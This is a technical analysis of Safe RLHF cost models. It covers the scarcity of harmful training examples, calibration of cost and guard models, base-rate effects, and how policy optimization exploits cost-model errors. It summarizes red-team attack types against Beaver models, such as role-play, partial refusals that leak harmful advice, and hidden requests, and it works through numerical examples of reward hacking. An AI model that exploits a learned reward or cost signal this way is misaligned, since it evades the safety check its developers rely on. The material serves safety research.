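Their objective averages the worst responses to each prompt and then averages across prompts, which can bring back safety compensation. If the cost model scores every answer to one prompt −10 and every answer to another +5, the worst responses to each prompt also average −10 and +5, so the overall figure is −2.5. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling the responses to different prompts before choosing the worst.

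### Harm with a low learned cost

If the cost model scores a harmful response as safe, neither a limit on the average cost nor the stricter limits will catch it. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful but are assigned a cost of −3, like the safe ones. The worst 1% then also average −3, RePO's penalty is zero, and RAD's comparison shows nothing unusual at any quantile.

Under RePO, a harmful response that the cost model misses contributes only its reward, so training encourages it if it is helpful enough. The experts found 56 harmful responses from CS-RLHF that its cost model had rated safe. A stricter limit changes how training treats responses with high learned costs, but these 56 had low learned costs.

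## Why harmful examples run short where the limit applies

In Safe RLHF, the responses that people label to train the cost model come from the same language model that is being made safer. Each successful round of training therefore leaves fewer harmful responses to label before the next one. The new cost model must then learn to recognize the remaining harm from few examples.

### How many labels a harmful example takes

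If a share $p$ of responses is harmful, people have to label about $100/p$ responses to find 100 harmful ones.

| Responses from | Share harmful | Labels needed for 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, on the test prompts | 53.08% | 190 |
| Beaver-v3, on the same prompts | 2.45% | 4,100 |
| A policy that does harm once in 10,000 responses | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |

At the lowest rate, a dataset as large as BeaverTails-330k, with its 334,000 labels, would contain only about 33 harmful examples.

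Pairs in which both answers are harmful become rare even faster. The cost model learns degrees of harm from these pairs, which made up 44% of the pairs in Safe RLHF's first round. At a harm rate of 2.45%, if the two answers to a prompt were harmful independently of each other, only about 6 pairs in 10,000 would contain two harmful answers, and finding 100 of them would mean collecting about 167,000 pairs. Harmful answers tend to cluster on the same prompts, so the real number is lower, but it would still be about 4,100 even if answers to the same prompt always shared a label.

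The 2.45% rate also comes from prompts that Dai and colleagues selected to provoke harmful responses, and they report no rate for ordinary use. If one in 100 ordinary prompts were like these and the policy answered the rest safely, about one response in 4,100 would be harmful, and finding 100 harmful examples would take about 410,000 labels.

Labels from earlier rounds remain available, and Dai and colleagues pooled all three rounds to train a cost model for evaluation. But the pooled examples mostly show how earlier, less safe models went wrong.

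### Too few examples of each kind

At Beaver-v3's rate, 1,000 labels yield about 25 harmful examples to cover 14 categories of harm. *SafeSteer* (2025), a paper on steering language models away from harmful answers, lists the number of labels in each category of BeaverTails-330k. The table combines the paper's training and test counts and shows how 25 harmful examples would divide among the categories if the proportions stayed the same.

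| Category | Labels in BeaverTails-330k | Expected among 25 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 | 12.0 |
| Unethical behavior without violence | 66,721 | 9.0 |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 32,159 | 4.3 |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 30,100 | 4.1 |
| Discrimination, stereotypes, injustice | 26,778 | 3.6 |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | 18,577 | 2.5 |
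| Privacy violations | 16,517 | 2.2 |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 | 1.4 |
| Sexually explicit content | 7,617 | 1.0 |
| Misinformation about ethics, law or safety | 4,243 | 0.6 |
| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 0.5 |
| Terrorism, organized crime | 2,735 | 0.4 |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 0.3 |
| Child abuse | 1,840 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up to more than 25 because a harmful answer falls into 1.7 categories on average. Violence has 48 times as many labels as child abuse. A batch of 1,000 labels would have about a 78% chance of containing no examples of child abuse, and collecting 100 examples would take about 410,000 labels, more than the dataset holds.

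Even the counts in the table overstate the variety of examples. BeaverTails-330k has about 3.3 labels for each question-answer pair, so 1,840 labels correspond to about 550 distinct pairs if the annotators agreed. With about six answers per question, those pairs could come from as few as 90 questions. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in the BeaverTails paper that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented.

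Results from PKU-SafeRLHF suggest that rare kinds of harm are harder to learn. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on that dataset to grade harmful answers by severity. The classifier found 85% of moderate harm, which made up 72.5% of the harmful pairs. It found 64% of severe harm and 47% of minor harm, which made up 14% and 13.5% of the pairs.

Scarcity may not be the only reason, since the boundaries between the grades are blurry. The classifier caught 94% of harmful pairs overall, so it probably graded most of the severe cases it missed as milder harm instead of labeling them safe. That mistake still matters for a cost model, because a severe harm with a low positive cost adds little to the average.

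### Harm that only the later policy produces

Training also changes the kind of harmful answer a policy gives. When researchers attacked the Beaver models between rounds, they found answers in which the model refused a request but still gave harmful information. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 said it could not answer, suggested a concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then refused again. Dai and colleagues call this partial harmfulness and describe it as a stage on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless.

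Alpaca-7B probably gave few answers that opened with a refusal and then gave harmful instructions, because it had not learned to refuse consistently. Training data drawn from its answers would include many refusals labeled safe and many plain instructions labeled harmful, but few answers that combined the two. A cost model trained on this data could easily learn to assign a low cost to answers that open with a refusal. More labels on Alpaca-7B's answers would strengthen that association, and only answers from the newer policy could correct it.

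Ji and colleagues' comparison of the two datasets fits this explanation. They applied Safe RLHF to three models, training each once with BeaverTails and once with PKU-SafeRLHF, and measured how often the trained model beat the original on harmlessness.

| Starting model | Trained with BeaverTails | Trained with PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, from the original LLaMA | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2, from Llama 2 | 63.8% | 94.0% |
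| Alpaca3, from Llama 3 | 77.1% | 92.5% |

The original Alpaca generated the answers in BeaverTails, while the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF came from all three models. PKU-SafeRLHF helped the original Alpaca by less than 3 points and the other two by 30 and 15. We would expect this if a cost model works best when trained on answers from the model it will judge. But PKU-SafeRLHF also has more varied questions and cleaner text, which may have helped some models more than others.

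### The cost model's accuracy from round to round

Dai and colleagues report how well each round's cost model predicted labels and rankings that it had not seen in training.

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safe-or-harmful accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| All rounds pooled | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The cost models ranked pairs of answers about equally well from round to round, but the share of responses they placed on the wrong side of zero rose from 4% in the first round to 15% in the second. The later models were worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, and the meaning of a limit of zero depends on that distinction.

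The test data may have become harder. From the second round on, it included prompts that researchers had written to defeat the current policy, and answers from a policy that made subtler mistakes. The first-round test was probably easy. BeaverTails (Ji et al.) reports the same 95.62% for a cost model tested on Alpaca-7B's answers to public prompts, so the two figures may well come from the same test.

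Noisier labels could also explain most of the drop. The agreement rate in BeaverTails-330k implies that about one safe-or-harmful label in ten is wrong. If errors at that rate were random, no cost model could match more than about 90% of the labels. The first-round model matched more than that, so its labels must have had fewer errors, or errors regular enough for the model to learn. If the first-round labels were almost all correct and the later ones had one random error in ten, an equally good cost model would match only about 86% of the later ones, which is close to the accuracy in the second and third rounds.

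Dai and colleagues also changed the training procedure after the first round by turning on the penalty for large scores. The published figures can't separate these explanations, because the model, the training data and the test data all changed together. Testing the second-round cost model on the first-round data would help separate them. A score of about 95% would mean that the newer data is harder, and a score of about 85% would mean that the model itself is worse. The pooled model provides only weak evidence. It was trained on all three rounds and was still less accurate than the average of the three separate models, so mixing in older data did not solve the problem.

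Overall accuracy is also a poor way to judge a model used to enforce a harm limit. A model that labeled every response safe would be about 97.5% accurate on Beaver-v3's test responses but would miss every harmful one. Dai and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were missed harms and how many were false alarms.

### Attacking the current policy

Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, raises the share of harmful responses. If one response in five to an attack prompt were harmful, finding 100 harmful examples would take 500 labels instead of 4,100. The examples would also come from the current policy, so they could include new kinds of failure, such as refusals that reveal harmful information.

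Besides partial harmfulness, Dai and colleagues identified three other types of successful attack. Some used role-play. Others involved asking for the advantages of something harmful. Beaver-v2, for example, listed benefits of restricting access to education, although it answered no when asked directly whether that was a good idea. The rest hid the harmful request among other instructions, as when Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race. Beaver-v3 refused all of the published examples.

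Red-teaming biases the data toward attacks the attackers think of. In Dai and colleagues' work, the attackers were members of the research team and added only a limited number of prompts. The evaluation set drew on the same attacks, so a good result there shows that the policy resists more attacks from the same people. It is weaker evidence of how the policy handles attackers with other ideas, or users who run into a harmful answer without trying to.

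Such data also contains a far higher share of harmful examples than ordinary use does, so the cost model's scores would need correcting before anyone could read them as probabilities of harm.

### Changing the mix of prompts and responses

Before each round, Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of ordinary requests, dangerous requests that the policy already handled well, dangerous requests that it did not, and new attacks. Labelers find more harm per label when the mix favors dangerous requests that the policy doesn't yet handle well. But the policy can relapse on requests it used to handle well, especially when training starts to favor helpfulness again, as it did in the third round. Labelers will notice the relapse only if enough of those requests stay in the mix.

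Researchers can also draw more unusual responses by raising the temperature. Ji and colleagues found that the model they trained for the BeaverTails paper gave unsafe answers at a temperature of 1.0 and was much safer at 0.001. Dai and colleagues collected responses at 0.001, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2, and the BeaverTails answers came from sampling at 1.5.

Suppose a policy has a 99% chance of opening its answer with "Sorry" and a 1% chance of opening with "Sure". At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "Sure" falls to 0.01%. At 1.2 it rises to 2.1%, and at 1.5 to 4.5%.

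However, both groups also used a cutoff called top-p, set at 0.95. At each step, it keeps only the most likely words that together reach 95% probability. "Sorry" has a probability above 95% at all these temperatures, so "Sure" could never appear in the labeled data. During reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues set top-p to 1, which keeps every word, so the policy could still write "Sure" and be rewarded for what followed.

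A real policy spreads its probability over many more words, but the cutoff still removes the unlikely ones. The people collecting labels therefore had no chance of seeing some of the rare responses that training could reinforce.

Sampling at high temperatures also produces nonsense. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues generated one answer to each question at the default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, then kept answers that were well formed and different from one another. This reduced garbled and unclear text by 32% compared with BeaverTails. Without such a filter, annotators spend time on text that no one would read as advice, and a cost model may learn to associate harm with broken sentences.

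### Letting models write the prompts

Language models can write prompts about kinds of harm that people rarely ask about. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a 70-billion-parameter version of Alpaca wrote 63.6% of the prompts, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a model without the usual safety training, wrote another 14.0%. Ji and colleagues wrote safety guidelines and example prompts for each of the 19 categories. They also gave the prompt-writing model definitions of the severity levels so it would write one prompt each for minor, moderate and severe harm. The model then added context to make the prompts longer and more varied.

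With this method, a developer can generate more prompts about child abuse or terrorism instead of waiting for them to turn up. The dataset contains at least 17,000 severe question-answer pairs. But the guidelines and examples determine what the model writes, so the prompts will probably miss kinds of harm that the researchers did not think of. Ji and colleagues still list underrepresented categories among the dataset's limitations and say specialized fields such as law, medicine and finance involve risks the 19 categories don't fully capture.

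Writing more prompts also doesn't guarantee harmful answers. The models that answered these prompts often complied because they had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. A later-round policy would refuse most of the same prompts, so harmful examples would run short again.

AI also helped label the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues report that this joint labeling was much more consistent than the all-human labeling of BeaverTails. But if an AI labeler misclassifies a certain kind of harm, it will do so consistently.

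### Training a sampler to find bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad response directly only when the policy happens to write it. As the policy improves, that happens less and less. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, a method that trains a second language model to look for such responses. The second model, the sampler, aims to write responses in proportion to

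$$\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\gamma r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to favor low rewards. The first factor keeps the search on responses that the policy might actually give.

Suppose one response in 10,000 has a reward 10 points below all the others. With $\gamma$ at 1, its weight grows by a factor of about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of an ideal sampler's outputs. A real sampler only approximates this distribution, so RePULSe reweights the sampler's outputs to bring them closer to the target. At each step, the policy trains on its own responses as usual, and a second term in the loss lowers the policy's probability of producing the sampler's outputs.

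The researchers first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a very small model, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. The model continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. They defined bad outputs by a hand-picked list of mostly swear words, so the measure didn't depend on the classifier's scores. Standard methods reduced the probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level. Average reward was nearly the same for all methods.

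They then trained two larger models on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some not.

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| A response counts as bad if its reward is | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

In both tests, RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between average performance and the share of bad outputs, though in the smaller test this held only where that share was low. It did so with half as many policy updates, because the sampler used the other half of the sampling budget. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated text added to the prompt, but the researchers tried this on only 10 prompts.

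RePULSe's advantage depended on training the policy almost to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, which slow convergence, ordinary methods given twice as many updates did better. The researchers also expect the sampler to struggle if the starting model is already safe, because it would find few bad outputs to learn from. A sampler trained to write harmful text would also be dangerous if it leaked from a lab with a capable model.

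RePULSe trains on the bad outputs but doesn't send them to people for labels. A developer could train on them and have people label them, choosing outputs for high learned cost instead of low reward. Labelers would then see many responses that the cost model scores as harmful, and could correct its false alarms.

But they would see even less of the harm that the cost model misses. In the example above, suppose that another one in 10,000 responses is harmful but scores the same as the safe ones. The ideal sampler would produce it only about once in 32,000 responses, because the response with the bad score takes up most of the sample. Finding missed harm requires a guide other than the cost model's score, such as human attackers, an independent judge or random checks of responses that the cost model passed as safe.

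## What a cost score says about the probability of harm

Dai and colleagues introduced the limit $d$ to control how likely the policy is to give a harmful response. But the limit applies to a cost, such as 2 or −3, rather than a probability. A formula derived from the cost model's training loss converts a cost into a probability. The formula depends on assumptions that become less realistic as training makes harm rarer.

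### When the logistic function gives a probability

Suppose a cost model learned only from safe-or-harmful labels. If 88% of annotators would call a response harmful, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(C)$ is 0.88, which means a cost of about 2. With enough data, $\sigma(C)$ would therefore approach the share of annotators who would call the response harmful. A cost of 0 would mean 50%, and a cost of −3 would mean 4.7%.

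The ranking term disturbs this. Take two responses, $a$ and $b$, to one prompt. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the shares of annotators who call each one harmful, and let $q$ be the share who rank $a$ as worse. Without the regularizer, the loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(C_a) = p_a + \big[q - \sigma(C_a - C_b)\big], \qquad \sigma(C_b) = p_b - \big[q - \sigma(C_a - C_b)\big]$$

If half the annotators call both responses harmful, the other half call both safe, and 90% rank $a$ as worse, the trained scores imply a 64% probability of harm for $a$ and 36% for $b$. The true figure is 50% for each, so the errors cancel and only the average over the pair is correct.

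Pandit and colleagues, who dropped rankings from their own cost model, give examples of answers labeled safe that Safe RLHF's cost model scored at 0.80 and 0.70. If those scores are costs, they correspond to a 69% and a 67% chance of harm. A few examples can't show that a model is miscalibrated, because about 31% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a 69% chance of harm are safe. Testing calibration would require collecting all the answers given a chance near 69% and counting how many are harmful.

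The regularizer also limits how safe a response can look. Without the ranking term, a response that every annotator calls safe would settle at a cost of about −3.4, which corresponds to a 3% chance of harm. Beaver-v3's responses on the test prompts have a lower harm rate, 2.45%. The ranking term can push some costs further down, but it separates responses from each other rather than matching their costs to how often they are harmful.

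Even a perfectly fitted cost model would give the probability that a response is labeled harmful, which differs from the probability that it is harmful. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a completely safe response is labeled harmful 10% of the time, and its cost should be −2.2, the log-odds of 10%.

### Ranking, classification and calibration

Ranking accuracy measures how often the cost model gives the higher cost to the response that people ranked as worse. Classification accuracy measures how often a response's score falls on the correct side of zero. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match actual rates of harm, so that, for example, 10% of the responses with a stated 10% chance of harm are harmful. A cost model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as simple changes to its scores show.

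| Change to the cost model | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to every cost | same | can change | changes |
| Multiply every cost by 3 | same | same | changes |
| Give every response the same cost, matching the overall harm rate | no better than chance | equal to the share of the larger class | perfect |

Researchers who use the released Beaver cost model as a measure of harm usually cite its accuracy. *Negating Negatives* (2024), for example, reports 70.44%, which matches the ranking accuracy that Dai and colleagues report for the cost model trained on all three rounds. That figure measures how well the model orders pairs, not how likely a response with a cost of 5 is to be harmful.

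The released Beaver cost models appear to have no published calibration test. Dai and colleagues report only ranking and classification accuracy. Peng and colleagues' results for Alpaca-7B allow a rough check. The released cost model gave Alpaca-7B's responses an average cost of 6.24, although 44% of them had costs of zero or less. The other 56% must therefore have averaged at least 11. The logistic function converts a cost of 11 into a 99.998% chance of harm, which implies about one error in 60,000 responses with that score. By comparison, Dai and colleagues' cost models put between 4% and 15% of test responses on the wrong side of zero.

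The released model is probably far too confident if we read its costs this way, although a few extreme scores could have raised that average and the two groups used different test data. At the other extreme, the average cost of −12.5 for Beaver-v1's responses would correspond to about one harmful response in 270,000. The first round of Safe RLHF had only about 31,000 labeled pairs, too few to support that estimate.

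### Two measures of calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the model gives to the class it chose, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. If a model is correct on 80% of the responses on which it is 90% confident, that bin has a gap of 10 percentage points.

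The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of harm, $\hat p$, and the outcome, $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score averages squared errors, so a response given a 90% chance of harm contributes an error of 0.01 if it is harmful and 0.81 if it is safe. Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score depends on how well a model separates harmful responses from safe ones. If half the responses are harmful, a model that gives every response a 50% chance of harm has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25.

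Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score can both look excellent when harm is rare and the model misses all of it. Suppose 245 of 10,000 responses are harmful and the model gives every response a 1% chance of harm. Its ECE is 1.45 percentage points and its Brier score is 0.024. The stated probability is off by 1 point for each safe response and 99 points for each harmful one, but there are so few harmful responses that both scores stay low.

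Errors can also cancel within a bin, because ECE groups confident "safe" classifications with confident "harmful" ones. Suppose a bin at 95% confidence holds 900 responses that the model classified as safe, of which 97% are safe, and 100 that it classified as harmful, of which 77% are harmful. Overall accuracy is 95%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, even though the "harmful" classifications are overconfident by 18 percentage points.

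### The same cost model when harm is rare

The probability that a response with a positive cost is harmful also depends on the base rate of harmful responses. Dai and colleagues' cost models from the later rounds classified about 86% of responses correctly. The table shows the results for 10,000 responses at the harm rates of Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3, assuming 86% accuracy on both safe and harmful responses.

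| | 53.08% harmful | 2.45% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the cost model flags | 4,565 | 211 |
| Harmful responses that it misses | 743 | 34 |
| Safe responses that it flags | 657 | 1,366 |
| Share of all responses that it flags | 52% | 16% |
| Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 87% | 13% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but at the lower harm rate a flagged response is probably safe. A developer who took the share of positive costs as the harm rate would estimate 16%, more than six times the true figure. Missed harmful responses make up 0.34% of all responses and one in seven of the harmful ones. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 1,600 flagged responses would be harmful.

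If we know both harm rates, we can correct the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response with cost $C$ is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid C)}{P(\text{safe} \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid \text{harmful})}{P(C \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. If harmful responses still get the same range of costs as before, and so do safe ones, the first fraction doesn't change. Only the second does. For a cost model that was calibrated at a base rate of $\pi_0$, the log-odds of harm at a new base rate of $\pi_1$ are therefore

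$$C + \ln\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1} - \ln\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

In Safe RLHF's first round, about 51% of the responses in the labeled pairs were harmful, so the last term is close to zero. If 2.45% of responses are harmful instead of half, the log-odds of harm fall by 3.7 at any given cost score. A response then has even odds of being harmful at a score of about 3.7 instead of 0.

| Cost | Chance of harm, equal classes | At 2.45% harm | At one in 10,000 |
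|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.13% | 0.0005% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.45% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 88% | 16% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 79% | 1.5% |

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption explicit for the safety classifier LLaDA-Guard in *Safety Reconstructed*. The classifier scores a response by how much better the label "unsafe" explains the text than "safe". The logistic function turns that score into a probability of harm only if the two classes are equally common. The researchers keep the threshold at zero anyway, because developers often don't know the harm rate in real use.

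### Why policy training breaks the correction

The correction assumes that harmful responses have become rarer but are otherwise unchanged. However, policy training acts directly on the costs, so it removes harmful responses with high costs and leaves those with low costs.

Suppose that half of a policy's responses have a cost of 2 and 88% of those are harmful, while the other half have a cost of −2 and 12% are harmful. The cost model is calibrated, and half of all responses are harmful. After further training, the policy gives only responses of the second kind, so 12% of its responses are harmful. The uncorrected reading of the cost is still right. Correcting for the fall in the harm rate from 50% to 12% lowers the log-odds by another 2 and gives a 1.8% chance of harm, which is too low by a factor of more than six.

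The right adjustment therefore depends on why harm became rarer. If the same policy gets fewer dangerous requests, the correction may be roughly right, although the safe answers will also change, since safe answers about bicycle repair differ from safe answers about burglary. If training selected responses by their cost, the uncorrected probability may be more accurate. Neither will be accurate if training also favors harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

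Peng and colleagues' results suggest that training changes safe responses too. The released cost model scored 9% of Beaver-v1's responses as harmful, and 4% of those from their own method, RePO. If the cost model wrongly flagged 14% of safe responses and caught 86% of harmful ones, it would flag at least 14% of any set. Either its false alarm rate was lower from the start, or training led the policies to write safe responses that the cost model recognizes more easily, such as plain refusals. Either way, the 86% figure from the original test data is a poor guide to the cost model's errors on the trained policy's responses.

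### What tests of guard models have found

Guard models are the systems most similar to cost models that have published calibration tests. They are safety classifiers that screen prompts or responses when a language model is in use. Like a cost model, a guard model reads a prompt and a response and produces a score, but developers usually train it only to give the right label.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) using each model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", or equivalent words, grouped into 15 bins. When the models classified responses, average ECE ranged from 11.4% for the best model to 28.0% for the worst. Most models were overconfident, and many of their predictions had probabilities above 90%.

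Two of the test sets came from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 2,000 responses each. ECE ranged from 10.9% to 32.3% on BeaverTails and from 9.4% to 30.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a similar ECE of 28% on BeaverTails for one guard model before extra training to make its verdicts consistent across paraphrases.

Calibration also depended on which language model had written the responses. On a set of jailbreak attacks, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for Llama 2's responses and 49.4% for Solar's. The subsets held only 69 and 45 responses, so chance accounts for some of the gap. Cost models could still have the same problem, because policy training changes the model whose responses they score.

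The prompt caused some errors. When Liu and colleagues replaced each response with a blank space, three versions of Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62–63% after safe prompts, but only 16–29% after unsafe ones. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. WildGuard's flag rate was 31 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, and LLaDA-Guard's was 6 points higher. A cost model with this weakness would assign too high a cost to good refusals of dangerous requests.

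Liu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant to make it less confident without changing any verdict. A constant fitted on a different dataset lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models but raised it for the ninth, which had been the best calibrated.

Newer guard models are better calibrated on average. Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guard models on seven test sets. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75%, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 9.5%. But it did not lead on the datasets closest to Safe RLHF. Five other models beat its 14.2% on BeaverTails, and two beat its 4.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

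Results for the same guard models also varied widely between studies. The table includes figures from *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026), which uses a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth curve.

| Guard model and test data | Liu and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% | 11.9% |
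| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 25.3% | 7.4% | – |
| WildGuard, BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% | – |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 23.3% | 6.0% | – |

One reason may be that the studies chose their test cases differently. From PKU-SafeRLHF, Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, while Liu and colleagues drew a random sample. If that choice can cut a model's expected calibration error by two thirds, a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated on responses from a newly trained policy.

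Jiang and colleagues' own model is more like a cost model, because it learns from both labels and rankings and serves as a reward in reinforcement learning. It also takes the safety rules as input, so developers can change them without retraining. Its calibration error was 1.7% on BeaverTails, whose training data was used to train it, and 7.6% on CoSApien, a set of 200 responses under safety rules that were not used in training.

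That shows that a model trained partly on rankings can still be well calibrated. But many of its rankings differ from Safe RLHF's because they compare the same response under a stricter and a more lenient rule. In Jiang and colleagues' ablation, adding these pairs lowered the calibration error on BeaverTails from 5.6% to 4.9%, and adding training examples with invented safety categories then lowered it to 1.7%. This suggests that the invented categories helped more than the pairs, although Jiang and colleagues credit the pairs with most of the improvement. The pattern was the same on CoSApien but reversed on a third dataset.

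Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained ProbGuard to estimate, from the first few tokens of a response, the probability that the full response will be unsafe. To get the target probabilities, they sampled 16 continuations of each opening and had a judge model label them. Given only the first ten tokens, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.7% to 9.9% across three language models and three sets of prompts, one of them from PKU-SafeRLHF.

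The same judge supplied the targets for both training and testing, so the result shows agreement with the judge, not with people. The judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of the test responses labeled safe. If it made errors at the same rate where 2.45% of responses were harmful, it would report about 8% as harmful. Most of the other guard models in the comparison were also built to classify finished text, not to predict how a response would end.

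None of these studies isolates rare harm. The BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF samples that Liu and colleagues used were 55% and 50% harmful, and even their least harmful response set was 17% harmful. Lek and colleagues included a set of entirely harmless prompts, which can reveal false alarms but not missed harm.

Huang and colleagues found that one existing guard model had an ECE of 18% on Llama 3's responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but only 0.9% on Gemma 2's. Gemma 2 probably gave so few harmful responses that almost any low estimate would have been close. The low ECE therefore doesn't show that the guard model could identify the harmful ones.

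### From calibration error to the limit and λ

Even with a perfectly calibrated cost model, Safe RLHF's limit on average cost would not limit the probability of harm, because very low costs on some responses could still offset high costs on others (safety compensation). If every response has a cost of −3, a calibrated model implies that 4.7% are harmful. If half have a cost of 4 and half a cost of −10, the average is still −3, but 49% are harmful. To control the probability of harm, a developer would have to convert each cost to a probability, $\sigma(C)$, and limit the average of those probabilities.

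Under the usual limit, the effect of a calibration error depends on its form. If the cost model is overconfident and every cost is twice as large as it should be, the same policies meet a limit of zero as would with calibrated costs. But a limit of −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, is equivalent to a looser limit of −1.5 on the calibrated scale.

An error that shifts every cost by the same amount always changes the effective limit. If costs are 3 points too low, a limit of zero allows a calibrated average of 3. The shift affects training only through $\lambda$. Suppose the true average is 1 point over the limit, so the learned average is 2 points under it. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.04, $\lambda$ should rise by 4% in the next step, but it falls by 8%, which weakens the penalty on harm.

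Missed harmful responses affect $\lambda$ much less than false alarms do. In the base-rate example, the cost model missed 34 harmful responses in 10,000. If it gave each of them a cost of −3 instead of 10, correcting all 34 would raise the average cost by 0.04, and $\lambda$ would rise by an extra 0.2% per step. If each of the 1,366 false alarms had a cost of 2 instead of −3, together they would add 0.68 to the average, about 15 times as much. Fixing only the false alarms would therefore lower the average cost and $\lambda$, which would weaken the penalty on the harm that the cost model does recognize.

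## How policy optimization exploits errors in the cost model

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not the scores are right. In Safe RLHF, training can exploit the cost model's errors in two ways. The reward pushes the policy toward harmful answers that look helpful, and the cost term doesn't counter this if the cost model scores those answers as safe. The cost term also pushes the policy toward whatever text the cost model scores lowest, which can be a needless refusal or an empty answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general pattern, in which strong enough optimization can turn small errors in a learned score into systematic exploitation.

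### How missed harm spreads

The helpfulness rankings teach the reward model to favor harmful answers that would work, and only the cost model counts against such answers.

Suppose the reference model answers a risky request in one of three ways. Half of its answers are refusals, with a reward of 0 and a learned cost of −5. Another 49.9% give safe help, with a reward of 2 and a cost of −3. The last 0.1% are harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, with a reward of 4 and the same cost of −3. The average cost is −4, below a limit of zero, so $\lambda$ falls toward zero.

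When $\lambda$ is zero, the best policy multiplies each probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is 1 for refusals, about 55 for safe help and about 2,981 for missed harm.

| KL weight β | Refusals | Safe help | Missed harm | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 1.0 | −4.0 |
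| 1 | 11.8% | 86.9% | 1.3% | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 88.7% | 9.7% | 2.2 | −3.0 |
| 0.25 | under 0.01% | 14% | 86% | 3.7 | −3.0 |

A developer can't detect the exploitation from the average cost, which rises to −3 and stops there, as it would if every answer were helpful and safe. During training, the developer would see reward rising and the average cost well below the limit.

Harmful answers that the cost model misses become more likely than safe, helpful ones when their reward advantage exceeds $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times rarer they were at the start. In this example, they were 499 times rarer and have a 2-point advantage, so they become more likely once $\beta$ falls below about 0.32. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used in Safe RLHF, a 1.4-point advantage would be enough for an answer that began a million times rarer.

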